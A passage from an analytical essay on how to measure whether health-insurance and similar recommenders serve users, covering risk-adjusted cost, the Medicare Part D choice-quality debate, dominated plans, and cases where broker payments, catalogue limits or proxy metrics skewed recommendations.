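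The result depends on which purchases go into the calculation. Abaluck and Gruber mainly used the drugs people bought during the year of cover, and repeated the calculation with the previous year's drugs and with predicted purchases. Using the year's actual purchases is reasonable for finding out what people ended up paying, but a test of a recommender should use only what the user and the operator could have known when the recommendation was made.

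A tester also has to decide how to count skipped care. If a plan charges so much for insulin that the user stops buying it, the user's spending falls, and a tester who relies on actual spending will count the missed treatment as a saving. Abaluck and Gruber avoided this by assuming that each person would buy the same drugs under every plan. This is a simplification, because people buy somewhat less when they have to pay more.

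### Adjusting the cost for risk

Expected cost treats a certain bill of $1,000 and a 20% chance of a $5,000 bill as equally bad. Someone who buys insurance usually does so because they disagree. The certainty-equivalent cost allows for this. It is the fixed amount that the user would find exactly as bad as the plan's uncertain cost. A common version assumes constant absolute risk aversion, meaning that a person's dislike of a given gamble does not depend on their wealth:

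certainty-equivalent cost = (1/*a*) ln E[exp(*a* × cost)]

E stands for the average weighted by probability, and *a* measures how strongly the user dislikes risk, per dollar. The exponential gives large bills extra weight, and the logarithm turns the result back into dollars. For Plan B with *a* = 0.0005, the steps are:

- healthy year: exp(0.0005 × 2,300) ≈ 3.158
- ill year: exp(0.0005 × 4,500) ≈ 9.488
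- weighted average: 0.8 × 3.158 + 0.2 × 9.488 ≈ 4.424
- certainty-equivalent cost: ln(4.424) / 0.0005 ≈ $2,974

Plan B's expected cost is $2,740, so this user would pay up to $234 more than that to avoid the uncertainty. The table repeats the calculation for other values of *a*. To make *a* more concrete, the second column shows the most that the user would pay to escape a 50% chance of a $1,000 bill.

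| *a* | Would pay to escape the gamble | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $2,880 | $2,740 | $3,180 | Plan B |
| 0.0003 | $537 | $3,779 | $2,871 | $3,201 | Plan B |
| 0.0005 | $562 | $4,457 | $2,974 | $3,215 | Plan B |
| 0.001 | $620 | $5,608 | $3,257 | $3,256 | Plan C, by $1 |
| 0.002 | $717 | $6,395 | $3,719 | $3,349 | Plan C |

Plan C is best when *a* is above about 0.001. As *a* rises further, the measure approaches the cost in an ill year. Plan A can be best for this user only if they enjoy risk, because its cost is higher on average than Plan B's and varies more.

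No calculation can determine which row of the table is right, because whoever sets *a* decides how much money a user should give up on average in return for safety. People's behaviour offers only a little guidance. In Abaluck and Gruber's main models, people put almost no weight on reducing risk, which implies an *a* close to zero. When the researchers allowed for people knowing more about their future drug needs than the records showed, *a* came out at about 0.0002, but they trust this part of their results least. Even a precise estimate would help only if people were choosing sensibly.

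The assumption about wealth is also a judgement, because it treats a $4,500 bill as equally bad for a surgeon and for a cleaner with no savings. A tester could use a higher *a* for people who would struggle to pay, but would have to justify the value chosen.

Researchers often use a shortcut and add *a*/2 times the variance to the expected cost. This is exact if costs follow a bell curve, but medical bills don't, since most are small and a few are very large. At *a* = 0.0005, its result is about $40 too low for Plan B and about $410 too low for Plan A, so the riskiest plan looks safer than it is.

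### Doctors, quality and the effort of switching

Suppose only Plan C covers a doctor whom the user has seen for ten years. If plans are compared by expected cost, Plan C is the right recommendation when keeping that doctor is worth more than $440 a year to the user. With *a* = 0.0005, the threshold falls to $241. The tester can ask users what they would pay to keep their doctor, or can report the threshold and let readers decide whether a user would plausibly value the doctor that much.

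Leaving doctors out of the measure can make losses look larger than they are. Gruber, Handel and colleagues (2020), in *Managing Intelligence*, studied agents on a private Medicare marketplace before and after they received an AI tool. Before the tool, customers enrolled in plans that cost them $1,260 more on average than the best financial option. Some of that money may have bought access to a preferred doctor, and a purely financial measure counts it all as loss. The tool had the same gap, since it scored expected cost and left doctors' networks to the agents. (The researchers all own stakes in Picwell, the company behind the tool.)

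Quality of care is even harder to measure. Abaluck and Gruber used a rating from 1 to 5 that CMS compiled from customers' views on service, drug pricing information and getting prescriptions filled. This rating is a proxy for how well an insurer treats its customers, but it is weak evidence of whether they get healthier. The researchers put a dollar value on quality based on how much extra premium people would accept for a better-rated plan. This assumes that people choose sensibly when it comes to quality, although they argue in the same study that people don't do so when it comes to cost.

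The effort of switching matters for anyone who already has a plan. A user on Plan A would save $140 a year on average by moving to Plan B, but might reasonably stay if avoiding the time and worry of the move is worth more than that to them. Abaluck and Gruber cite a survey in which older people spent an average of three hours choosing a drug plan. At $20 an hour, that time is worth $60, which is enough to cancel only a small saving.

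The value of moving people to another plan depends heavily on why they stay in their current one. They may dislike the paperwork, they may like something about their plan that no dataset records, or they may not know that a better plan exists. Moving them has a real downside in the first two cases but may have none in the third. Ketcham, Kuminoff and Powers (2016), in *Estimating the Heterogeneous Welfare Effects of Choice Architecture*, simulated a policy that would place people in their cheapest drug plan by default. More than 80% of people benefited if they could leave the new plan without effort. The gains disappeared if leaving cost them between $65 and $198 on average, depending on the other assumptions.

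### Do people's choices show what is good for them?

A tester could avoid all these judgements by letting people's choices set the standard. Economists call this revealed preference, the assumption that if someone picks Plan A when Plan B is available, Plan A suits them better. A recommender would then work well if it predicted what its users would have picked for themselves. There has been an unusually detailed dispute over whether people's choices are a safe standard in the case of Medicare's drug plans.

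Abaluck and Gruber's sample contained 477,393 people who chose a drug plan in 2006, the programme's first year. Only 12.2% chose the cheapest plan for the drugs they went on to use. The average person could have saved 30.9% of their total spending on premiums and drugs. A dislike of risk did not explain this, because over 70% of people could have chosen a cheaper plan whose costs were no more variable than their own plan's, with a typical saving of 23.3%.

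The researchers then estimated how much weight people gave to each feature of a plan. A well-informed buyer should care equally about a dollar of premium and a dollar of expected out-of-pocket cost. In the models that allowed for differences between brands, people gave the premium more than five times as much weight. They also behaved as if cover for the "donut hole", a band of drug spending that the standard plan did not insure, was worth over $300 more than it would save them. On a measure that combined cost, risk and the quality rating, Abaluck and Gruber put the loss from poor choices at 27% of total costs. In *Heterogeneity in Choice Inconsistencies Among the Elderly* (2011), they found that the neglect of out-of-pocket costs varied surprisingly little with age, sex or predicted drug spending.

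A recommender that copied such choices and gave out-of-pocket costs a fifth of their proper weight would estimate the cost of Plan A at $1,536 and Plan B at $2,148, so it would recommend Plan A.

Ketcham, Kuminoff and Powers (2016), in a comment also titled *Choice Inconsistencies among the Elderly*, disagreed that the choices were so bad. They used Medicare's own, more complete records and a more permissive test. They checked whether any reasonable set of tastes could explain each choice, rather than fixing how much each feature should matter. A decision failed only if another available plan was at least as good on every feature considered and better on some. Of the decisions people made from 2006 to 2010, 79% passed.

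Abaluck and Gruber (2016), in a reply with the same title, objected that almost any choice can pass such a test. Choosing a plan that costs thousands of dollars more passes if its quality rating is very slightly higher, and each feature added to the test lets more choices pass. They pointed to a narrower comparison in their critics' results, which considered only cost and risk among plans of the same brand. Where a brand offered a plan that was worse on both, 38% of people chose such a plan in 2006, compared with 46% if they had picked at random. By 2010, 23% still did, although a brand typically offered only two or three plans.

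The two sides also argued over how much people would have to value a plan's unmeasured advantages for their choices to make sense. Ketcham and colleagues put the median at $47. Abaluck and Gruber replied with an example in which someone picks a plan when a second plan costs $10 less and is slightly safer, and a third costs $300 less and is equally safe. An unmeasured advantage worth just over $10 would explain rejecting the second plan, but it would have to be worth over $300 to explain rejecting the third. Abaluck and Gruber compared each choice with the cheapest plan that was no riskier and got a median of $166 and a mean of $246. They are right to use this comparison, because a choice makes sense only if it beats every alternative, including the cheapest.

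Abaluck and Gruber conceded that their 2011 data had wrongly suggested that heavy and light users of drugs were about equally likely to buy donut-hole cover. The complete records showed that heavy users bought it more often. Even so, among people whom the cover would have saved money, only 22% had it, and the rest lost an average of $590. With the new records, the overall loss was 19.6% of costs, or $272 per person. It was still 16.4% when the researchers treated every unmeasured feature of a plan as a real benefit.

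Much of the remaining disagreement is about insurer brands. If preferring a particular insurer counts as part of a person's welfare, paying more for its plans is not a mistake. Ketcham and colleagues listed possible reasons for such a preference, including better service, nearby pharmacies, fewer drugs that need the insurer's approval, and having the same insurer as a spouse. Abaluck and Gruber added measures of pharmacy access and approval rules to their model, and the estimated loss hardly changed.

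In the marketplace that Gruber and colleagues studied, the influence of most insurers' brands on plan choice fell by about 90% or more once agents had the AI tool. The exception was Kaiser Permanente, which provides medical care as well as insurance. This suggests that people had used most brands as a substitute for information about cost, although the tool may also have led agents to overlook real differences that it did not score.

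On balance, the evidence supports treating people's choices as a useful but unreliable measure of what is good for them. The 79% figure means that someone could defend most decisions, which is a much weaker claim than that most people chose well. Choices are most useful where people can easily judge what they are getting, such as a familiar doctor, and are a poor guide where the best plan depends on arithmetic that few people do.

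### Dominated plans

Revealed preference cannot justify the choice of a dominated plan, which is one that leaves the user worse off than another available plan whatever their medical bills turn out to be. Suppose two plans are identical except that one has a $500 deductible and the other a $1,000 deductible, and the plan with the lower deductible costs $600 a year more in premiums. The lower deductible can save the user at most $500 a year, so anyone who buys that plan ends up $600 worse off in a year without medical bills and $100 worse off in a year with very large ones.

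A dominated plan is worse than the alternative in every state of health, so the tester does not need to know how likely the user is to fall ill or how the user feels about risk. The user's preferences for particular brands or doctors don't matter either, because both plans offer the same ones. Since these are the disputed parts of the welfare measure, economists who disagree about drug plans can still agree that a dominated plan is a bad choice.

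In *Choose to Lose* (2017), Saurabh Bhargava, George Loewenstein and Justin Sydnor studied a US firm that offered its employees many health plans, which differed only in the premium and in how the employee shared the cost of care. Because of how the firm set prices, a high-deductible plan dominated nearly every otherwise identical plan with a lower deductible. Most of the 23,894 employees chose a dominated plan, and the excess spending equaled 24% of their premiums. Low-income employees were more likely to make this mistake, and most employees did not switch to a better plan the following year.

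The researchers then ran experiments with hypothetical choices to find out why. They found that many people did not understand how premiums and deductibles combine. Neither the length and complexity of the menu nor an informed wish to avoid high deductibles was the main cause.

Such menus are common. Liu and Sydnor (2022), in *Dominated Options in Health-Insurance Plans*, compared high- and low-deductible plans across US employers. At roughly half the firms, the high-deductible plan was financially better across a wide range of medical needs, with expected savings typically above $500 a year. This may have an innocent explanation, since people in low-deductible plans tend to cost more to insure and employers may pass that difference on through the premium.

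Dominance still rests on the assumption that users can move money from one month to another. An employee without savings might prefer an extra $50 a month in premiums to a sudden $500 bill in January. That could justify some people's choices in the example, but paying $600 over a year to avoid a $500 bill would be an expensive way to borrow.

A recommender that puts a dominated plan first has failed on any sensible measure, but avoiding that mistake is little evidence that it works. None of the three plans in the menu dominates another, so a check for dominated plans would never catch a recommender that sent every user to Plan C. Abaluck and Gruber compare counting dominated choices to judging economic growth by the number of personal bankruptcies.

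### Averages that hide losers

Even a good measure can mislead when a tester averages it over different people. Suppose 1,000 people are on Plan A, of whom 700 have a 5% chance of an ill year and 300 have a 70% chance. A recommender moves everyone to Plan B. Each healthier person's expected cost rises by $340, and each sicker person's falls by $1,740. The average gain is $284, but 70% of the people are worse off. Keeping the healthier group on Plan A and moving the sicker group to Plan C would leave nobody worse off on this measure and raise the average gain to $585.

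Which people lose also depends on the measure. With *a* = 0.0005, the 700 healthier people each gain about $363 from moving to Plan B, because it protects them against the rare $7,200 year. A report should therefore give the share of people who lose and the size of their losses under each measure. It should also break the results down by income and health, since a $340 loss is much more serious for some people than for others.

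Ketcham and colleagues show how to measure what is good for users when some of them are badly informed. They treated a choice as informed if the person (or whoever had helped them choose) knew that out-of-pocket costs differ between plans and some reasonable set of tastes could explain the choice. About 58% of choices met both conditions. They then used the preferences of informed people to estimate what similar but misinformed people would want.

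This is a sensible compromise between trusting every choice and trusting none. But it assumes that the two groups want the same things once the model adjusts for income, education, age, drug use and similar differences. The informed group was younger, better educated and less likely to have dementia, so the two groups' needs may still differ.

### When the measures disagree

The safest way to report a result is to calculate regret under each measure on the list. For the user with a 20% chance of an ill year, the menu gives:

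| Measure | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | $140 | $0 | $440 |
| Certainty-equivalent cost, *a* = 0.0005 | $1,483 | $0 | $241 |
| Certainty-equivalent cost, *a* = 0.002 | $3,046 | $370 | $0 |
| Cost in an ill year | $3,300 | $600 | $0 |

Plan A is worse than Plan B in every row, so a tester can say that a recommender that puts Plan A first has failed this user, without deciding how much risk people should accept. The table doesn't use the premium alone as a measure, because that would ignore other money the user will have to pay. Neither Plan B nor Plan C is better on every measure. A good recommender would ask this user how they would cope with a year that cost them $4,500, or would show both plans and explain the difference.

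Ketcham and colleagues take a similar approach to policy, simulating each one under opposite assumptions about how well it would work and why people stay in their plans. Under all of these assumptions, limiting each insurer to two drug plans left at least two-thirds of people worse off, while giving people personal information about costs left at least three-quarters better off or unaffected. The conclusion about default plans was much less robust because it depended on how hard it was to leave them.

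Another option is to combine several measures into a rule for when to switch someone's plan. *Having trouble picking the right health insurance plan?* (Handel, 2016) describes an algorithm that would move people to a new plan automatically but let them switch back. In an example with a diabetic patient, it switches the patient only if the new plan saves at least $1,000 a year on average, covers the patient's doctors, and adds no more than $500 to costs in the worst possible year. Handel warns that an aggressive version could harm many people even if the average person gained.

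Strict thresholds avoid most of that harm but also give up benefits. In the three-plan menu, Handel's rule would never move the user from Plan A to Plan B, because the expected saving is only $140. With a $100 threshold, it would move the user if Plan B covered their doctors. The move would reduce the cost of an ill year by $2,700.

The list of measures has to be short, because each new measure gives a bad recommendation another chance to look good. Abaluck and Gruber's complaint about the permissive test therefore applies here too. An operator could defend almost any recommendation by adding a measure on which its preferred plan wins. To prevent this, each measure should describe something users would recognise as a benefit to them, and the range of *a* should cover only attitudes to risk that people plausibly have.

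## How payers' interests enter a recommender

A recommender can use a sound measure of welfare, calculate it correctly and still send people to the plan that pays its operator most. The scoring formula ranks only the plans it is given, and only for users who get as far as the recommender. Other people may decide how the ranking appears on the screen. In every row of the table below, the software scores the invented menu by expected cost alone, for the user with a 20% chance of an ill year.

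| Change outside the score | Plan the user gets | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| None | Plan B | $0 |
| A commercial deal keeps Plan B out of the catalogue | Plan A | $140 |
| A filter switches off Plans A and B | Plan C | $440 |
| The phone system sends the user to agents who sell only Plan C | Plan C | $440 |
| Plan C appears above the best-scoring plan, and 30% of users take whatever is on top | Plan C for 30%, Plan B for the rest | $132 on average |
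| Nobody answers the user's call | Whatever they had before | Unknown |

A test of the scoring formula would find nothing wrong in any of these cases. (At the hotel site Trivago, by contrast, payments affected the ranking formula itself.)

### Plans that never reach the catalogue

iSelect, an Australian comparison website, told users that it compared every electricity plan its partner retailers offered and recommended the most suitable or competitive one. According to Australia's competition regulator, the ACCC, iSelect's commercial deals in fact limited how many plans those retailers could load into its system. Some cheaper plans from its preferred partners were available only through its call centre, so people who relied on the website never saw them. iSelect earned a commission when a user bought a plan.

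iSelect admitted that it had misled users between November 2016 and December 2018, and in 2020 the Federal Court ordered it to pay A$8.5 million. The company said that the case had not shown deliberate deception.

The regulator said that about 38% of the people who compared electricity plans with iSelect might have found a cheaper plan by shopping around or using the government's site, Energy Made Easy. The limit on uploads probably doesn't explain all of that, because a wider search would also include retailers that had no deal with iSelect. The percentage also doesn't measure how much money people could have saved.

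iSelect's code also contained an ordinary error. From March 2017 to November 2019 it understated the price of some plans by up to A$140 a quarter, which affected almost 5,000 people. Someone who checked only the arithmetic would have found this error and missed the limit on uploads, which came from iSelect's deals with retailers. The records that reveal such a limit are the deals themselves and a fuller catalogue, such as the government's, to compare with the site's.

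US health insurance has a similar weak point. In 2019, Tara Straw of the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a Washington think tank, warned about direct-enrolment websites, which are private sites that sell exchange plans outside HealthCare.gov. She said they could divert people to short-term plans, which may not cover existing illnesses and often pay brokers a higher commission.

### The case against eHealth, GoHealth and SelectQuote

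The most detailed account of payments affecting several stages of one system comes from a lawsuit that is still undecided. In its 2025 *Complaint in Partial Intervention of the United States of America*, the US Department of Justice accuses the insurers Aetna, Humana and Anthem (now Elevance Health) of paying the brokers eHealth, GoHealth and SelectQuote to steer people on Medicare into the insurers' plans. The brokers sold mostly by telephone. All six companies deny the allegations, which cover 2016 to at least 2021. The account below is the government's, although much of it rests on quotations from the companies' messages.

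The brokers generally understood that most insurers would pay the maximum commission that Medicare allowed. The US Department of Justice alleges that the three insurers tried to stand out by making further payments, which their contracts described as marketing. Anthem allegedly paid GoHealth more than $230 million between 2017 and 2021, and Aetna allegedly paid the three brokers more than $80 million in total. Humana's alleged payments to GoHealth grew from $8.5 million in 2017 to about $53 million in 2021.

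These sums were large compared with the commission, which Medicare capped at $539 in most of the country in 2021. For the first months of that year, Anthem and GoHealth allegedly discussed a marketing fee of $330 and an administrative fee of $340 per enrolment. An insurer may lawfully pay a broker market value for real administrative services. But with those fees, a recommender with a commission weight of 1 could have favoured an Anthem plan that left the user up to $670 worse off than a rival's plan, if the rival paid only the commission.

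The government believes the insurers were really paying for sales rather than leads, meaning contacts with possible customers. In March 2019 SelectQuote billed Humana $2,925,000 for a quantity of 13,000, while the contract referred to 110,000 leads. When a Humana employee asked about the mismatch, SelectQuote changed the invoice to 110,000 leads. A SelectQuote executive later testified that the services had not changed and that the commitment was for 13,000 policies. Aetna's contract with GoHealth set a fee for leads, but Aetna allegedly paid it only for new policies that lasted at least 90 days. A GoHealth manager wrote that a draft of this deal looked "very close to a commission".

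The alleged deals also came with sales targets, so the broker's preferred insurer could change during the year. GoHealth fell short of its target for Anthem in the first nine months of 2020, and the two companies allegedly added the missing 8,933 sales to the target for the last quarter. SelectQuote had less reason to sell Humana plans in March 2020, because Humana would pay marketing money on only about 31,000 sales and SelectQuote had probably passed that number. An executive therefore wanted one of its sales teams to sell as many Aetna plans as possible. A customer could have received different advice a month earlier, even if the plans and the customer's health were the same.

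### Which callers reach an agent

People who called the brokers typically entered their date of birth and postcode into an automated menu. The US Department of Justice alleges that the brokers' systems used those details, and any others that came with the lead, to score the call before an agent answered. The systems could then move the call up the queue, send it to a particular team or leave it unanswered.

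eHealth allegedly had one score for how likely a caller was to enrol and which insurer they would tend to choose, and another for the revenue it could expect from the call. GoHealth's Medicare president said that the company sometimes left twice as many people waiting as it served, and that it decided whom to answer by the value of the call to the business.

A simple score of this kind multiplies the chance that a caller will enrol with an insurer by what the broker would earn from that insurer. Suppose one caller has a 30% chance of enrolling with an insurer that pays the broker $1,200, and another has a 50% chance of enrolling with one that pays $540. The first call scores $360 and the second $270, so the first caller gets an agent sooner, although the second is more likely to enrol.

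GoHealth also allegedly added an "Anthem override" to its call scoring that raised the value of calls in Anthem's favour. In the invented example, a $100 override for the second caller's insurer would raise that call's value to $370 and reverse the order, with no change in the callers or the plans.

The score could also determine which plans a caller heard about. A 2018 eHealth document proposed sending a call first to agents who sold only one insurer's plans when a sale for that insurer was valuable enough. SelectQuote set up a subsidiary called Tiburon, whose agents allegedly sold only Humana plans for years without making this clear to callers. They could transfer a caller to colleagues who offered more plans, but SelectQuote paid them much less for a transfer than for a Humana sale.

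SelectQuote's president estimated in 2016 that Humana would have won only about 26% of these agents' sales if the agents had sold for several insurers. The government concludes that the other 74% or so would have gone to competitors. Humana was helping to pay for the team, so SelectQuote had a reason to make it look effective. But even if only half that many sales would have gone to competitors, the choice of team changed the plan for more than a third of these customers.

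### Switching off rival plans

Agents who sold for several insurers looked up plans in a quoting tool. The US Department of Justice alleges that managers removed insurers from it to meet sales commitments. In February 2016 Humana agreed to pay eHealth $250,000. Two days after the agreement took effect, an eHealth manager asked colleagues for five to seven states where he could "shut off another carrier" to produce more Humana sales. A week later he told a colleague to turn off UnitedHealthcare's regular Medicare Advantage plans in the call centre for Tennessee, Indiana and North Carolina. Humana's sales through eHealth allegedly rose immediately.

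In April 2017, SelectQuote temporarily stopped selling Aetna plans, before Aetna had agreed to any marketing payments. It also gave other reasons, including customers not keeping their policies. In October, it sent Aetna its first marketing invoice and immediately resumed selling Aetna plans in some states. The next month, an analyst described a new feature that could suppress an insurer's plans state by state.

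The sales figures from the following year are consistent with steering. Aetna promised SelectQuote $1.5 million for 7,000 sales. Aetna's share of SelectQuote's Medicare Advantage sales then rose from 13% in September 2018 to an average of 27% in the last three months of the year, while UnitedHealthcare's fell from 43% to 24%. The government says this shift would not have happened without the money.

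The percentages alone do not fully support that conclusion. Medicare's annual enrolment period begins in October, when insurers offer their plans for the next year, so some of the change may reflect better Aetna plans. SelectQuote also predicted in a spreadsheet that switching off UnitedHealthcare in certain states would raise Aetna's sales by only 2.23%, far too little to explain the whole shift. Still, the spreadsheet is good evidence that SelectQuote considered removing a rival to sell more Aetna plans.

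### The order on the screen and the agent's pay

Ranking a plan lower can also reduce its sales. In March 2021 a GoHealth product manager allegedly asked the technical staff to put Anthem's plans at the top when agents opened the plan marketplace, because Anthem had made the largest marketing commitment of any insurer. This would have kept every plan in the catalogue and left every predicted cost unchanged.

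GoHealth also allegedly paid its agents more for selling Anthem plans, and later changes to their pay provide a rough test of the effect. On 1 April 2020, it announced that agents would earn the same whichever insurer they sold, to encourage them to choose the best plan. A manager noted that Anthem sales in Chicago fell under the new scheme. From 11 to 15 May, GoHealth ran a contest that rewarded some agents for Anthem sales, and the manager observed that sales rose. Sales were lower on 18 May, when there was no contest, and GoHealth started another contest on 20 May.

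The comparison covers only a short period, and a Monday may differ from a Friday. But sales moved with agents' pay several times within two months, while the plans available for the year stayed largely the same. This is better evidence of steering than a comparison of market shares. The US Department of Justice reports that Anthem's share of GoHealth's sales at times exceeded 30%, compared with 4% to 6% nationally. Some of that gap would exist without steering individual callers if GoHealth sold mainly in places where Anthem was strong. The absence of large rivals from GoHealth's catalogue would also raise Anthem's share, although Humana and Anthem allegedly used their payments to keep some of those rivals out.

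Some agents objected. In November 2020, one told a manager that the UnitedHealthcare and Humana plans looked better than Anthem's in nine cases out of ten, and that recommending them would cost her thousands of dollars over the enrolment season.

GoHealth's managers also allegedly weighed the payments against the cost of customers leaving. In March 2021 they discussed closing the team that concentrated on Anthem, whose customers left their plans relatively quickly. These departures reduced the commissions GoHealth could expect in later years, but a senior director wrote that Anthem's marketing money more than made up for the loss. Another executive put that money at 40% of the value of a policy, so by his reckoning the team was worth keeping unless its retention was 40% worse.

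### Turning away people with disabilities

Most people join Medicare at 65. Those who join earlier generally qualify because of a disability, so date of birth is an easy proxy for disability. Insurers must accept these members, and Medicare pays more for members it expects to need more care. The US Department of Justice alleges that Humana and Aetna nevertheless found members under 65 unprofitable and pressed brokers to enrol fewer of them. According to an Aetna table from February 2016, the company's spending on the under-65s enrolled by eHealth was over 130% of what Medicare paid it for them.

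In some cases the alleged response was a change to the software. In April 2016 eHealth executives agreed to leave Aetna plans visible to agents but disable the enrol button for younger callers. In June the company changed the quoting tool to filter out Aetna plans for people under 65. For at least a month, agents could not see those plans for callers of that age in certain states, even if one would have suited the caller.

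Other callers never received a quote. A GoHealth executive wrote in March 2016 that the company was "kicking out" one supplier's calls from people under 65. HealthPlanOne, a broker that is not a defendant, told Humana that it was limiting leads under 65 from its website to 25% of the total. It also planned to send younger callers elsewhere once it reached its daily limit. The government says that, in many cases, callers whom the phone system sent elsewhere heard only ringing. In 2017 eHealth asked its suppliers to stop passing on calls from people under 65 in counties where Aetna sold plans.

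People with disabilities made up 52% of eHealth's Humana enrolments in 2016 and 23% in 2020, according to a chart that Humana made. The percentage could have fallen without eHealth turning anyone away, for instance if its advertising had attracted more people over 65, and eHealth did change its advertising. The filters are more direct evidence that eHealth turned people away. A study of completed recommendations would miss this harm, because the people affected received no recommendation or had already lost some of their options. Detecting it would require a log of rejected calls or the settings used to reject them.

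### What happened to the users

Complaints to Medicare are the main evidence of harm. Humana's data for 2021 showed nearly 10 complaints for every 1,000 sales that GoHealth made through one television advertisement, more than 16 times the rate of another broker. GoHealth's own figures allegedly put the complaint rate of an Anthem team in Charlotte at nearly five times its national rate.

Some of the individual losses were large. The US Department of Justice describes a cancer patient who had traditional Medicare and TRICARE, the health programme for military families, which covered their share of the bills. An eHealth agent persuaded them to switch to a Humana plan whose network did not include their doctors, and the patient faced $17,000 in costs.

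Complaints are an imperfect measure of whether a plan fits. Many of these complaints came from people who said they had never agreed to enrol. Enrolling people without their agreement is a serious wrong, but a different one from recommending the second-best plan. Complaints also leave out people who don't notice they are overpaying. In describing the harm, the government does not estimate how much worse off the average customer was than they would have been on the best available plan.

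A comparison within SelectQuote gives a better idea of the effect of restricting the catalogue. One of its teams focused on selling plans from Wellcare, another insurer that paid it. In one period, complaints about this team were 33% higher than under SelectQuote's general sales model. A senior director explained that other agents sold Wellcare only when it was the best plan for the client, while this team sold it even when a rival's plan was a better fit. An executive added "We don't want to say this" when he forwarded the explanation.

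### The companies' answer and the court

The False Claims Act lets the US government recover up to three times its losses from anyone who knowingly makes false claims for public money. The government argues that the insurers' claims for Medicare payments were false because the enrolments resulted from kickbacks or because the companies had discriminated against people with disabilities. In the *Joint Statement* (2026), which both sides filed on 19 May, all the defendants deny the remaining allegations and say their practices were lawful and followed CMS regulations.

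On 25 March 2026 Judge Denise Casper dismissed the unjust enrichment claim and let the rest of the case continue. At this stage a judge asks only whether the alleged facts, if true, could amount to a violation, so the ruling is not evidence that anyone steered a customer.

On 30 April the companies asked Casper to reconsider one legal point. The law on kickbacks covers payments for recommending an "item or service" that a federal health programme pays for. In *Defendants' Motion for Partial Reconsideration* (2026), they argue that a Medicare Advantage plan is itself a federal health programme under this law, so it cannot also be an item that such a programme pays for. They also argue that the judge confused this question with whether the brokers had received anything of value. If they are right, the four counts that rest on the kickback law would fail, but the disability counts would remain.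 The argument does not concern what the brokers' software did.

A trial is a long way off. In May, both sides proposed gathering evidence until May 2027 and arguing until at least April 2028 over whether the case can end without a trial. Neither side considered the case ready for mediation.

Investigators would have learned little from the contracts alone, which described leads, calls and small insurer-branded web pages. An eHealth director told a colleague in a chat that the sales commitments were "verbal over the phone and on spreadsheets". Andrew Shea, a former eHealth marketing executive, began the case by suing on the government's behalf in November 2021. After a three-year investigation, the government could quote emails, chats, recorded calls and sworn testimony. The most useful records for understanding the software are the dated ones, because an investigator can compare them with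 the dates of the payments. These are the request to move Anthem's plans up, the instructions to switch insurers off in particular states, and the agents' bonus plans.

### Cash in Schwab's portfolios

A payer's interest can also enter through a setting that the user never thinks to question. Schwab Intelligent Portfolios is a robo-adviser, software that chooses and manages each client's investments. Schwab advertised it as having no advisory or hidden fees, but it kept part of each client's money in cash at Schwab's own bank. The bank lent that money out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients.

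Suppose a client holds $10,000 of a $100,000 portfolio in cash earning 0.5%. If other investments could earn 3% without making the whole portfolio riskier, the cash costs the client $250 a year. If the bank lends the cash out at 2.5%, it earns $200 after paying the client's interest. A firm that knowingly accepts this exchange has a commission weight of at least 1.25. Its software could still find the best mix for the other $90,000.

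Cash has legitimate uses, since it keeps its value when markets fall. But in 2022 the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates investment advisers, used Schwab's own data to find that, under most market conditions, the cash in Schwab's portfolios would leave clients with less money for the same amount of risk. Schwab had told clients between 2015 and 2018 that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined the amount of cash. Its subsidiaries paid $187 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings.

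### Medical alerts that an opioid maker paid for

Practice Fusion supplied American doctors with software for patients' records that also displayed alerts during appointments, suggesting tests or treatments to consider. In January 2020 the company agreed to pay $145 million to resolve criminal and civil investigations, and admitted taking kickbacks from an opioid maker. The US Justice Department said the drug maker had paid nearly $1 million for a pain alert meant to increase prescriptions of its extended-release opioids.

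Here the payment affected both when the advice appeared and which options it contained. According to the department, Practice Fusion let drug companies that sponsored alerts help choose the medical guidelines behind them and the conditions that triggered them. A program could follow those conditions exactly and still give bad advice. The patient receiving the treatment would normally not see the alert or know that anyone had paid for it.

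The pain alert appeared more than 230 million times between 2016 and 2019. Prosecutors said that doctors who received it prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than doctors who did not. Doctors who received the alert may have treated more patients in pain, so the difference does not measure the alert's effect. The evidence of its purpose is much stronger, because Practice Fusion pitched it to the drug maker by pointing to the extra opioid sales it would bring.

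## How a well-meant recommender ends up with the wrong objective

A recommender can fail its users even if nobody pays to influence it. These failures are often harder to find than those caused by payments because there are no invoices or sales targets as evidence, and in many cases every figure the recommender shows is true.

### Scores that reward the wrong thing

A charity that earns no commission might list plans by premium, because the premium is certain and everyone understands it. On the invented menu, its site would put Plan A first and could state every term correctly. A user who chose Plan A would still be $140 a year worse off on average than with Plan B, or about $1,483 worse off when measured by certainty-equivalent cost (with *a* = 0.0005).

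Most users would never notice, because Plan A costs less than Plan B in a healthy year. Over five typical years, a user on Plan A saves a total of $2,000 in the four healthy years and loses $2,700 in the ill one. In any one year, about 80% of users would pay less than they would have on Plan B, and the charity could publish that figure in good faith.

Many people could make this mistake this autumn, when about 4.3 million have had to look for a new Medicare Advantage or drug plan because insurers left the market. KFF Health News' *Medicare Open Enrollment* advises them to add up the other costs before choosing a plan with a low premium, because many plans are raising copayments and out-of-pocket limits.

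Clicks are an even weaker proxy, since a click shows only that a listing got someone's attention. Operators like to train on them because they arrive within seconds. The clearest example of a misaligned objective in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) is software that ranks videos and posts by engagement, which has contributed to clickbait and addiction. A plan site that learned from clicks could promote free gym memberships.

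Completed enrolments are harder to judge. Suppose everyone who enrols takes the plan listed first, and 500 of every 1,000 visitors enrol when that is Plan B, compared with 600 when it is Plan A. An operator that counts enrolments will put Plan A first. The 500 people who would have enrolled anyway then lose $140 each, or $70,000 in total. The change is worthwhile only if the other 100 gain more than $700 each, on average, from having insurance. They might, but the enrolment count doesn't measure that gain.

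A satisfaction survey at checkout has a similar weakness, because people answer it before they have used the plan, so it measures how pleasant the site was. Removing the site's questions about prescriptions would probably improve the survey results and make the recommendations worse.

### What the score leaves out

Medicare Plan Finder, the government's comparison site, had no information about provider networks until autumn 2025. Users who wanted to keep a doctor had to leave the site and check with each plan or with the doctor (Medicare Rights Center, 2025). The site could estimate drug costs perfectly and still lead someone to a plan that excluded their cardiologist. The omission mattered because Medicare Advantage networks include, on average, only about half as many doctors as traditional Medicare, according to KFF figures cited in HEALTH CARE un-covered's *Medicare Open Enrollment Starts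 Tomorrow. Here's What the Ads Won't Tell You*.

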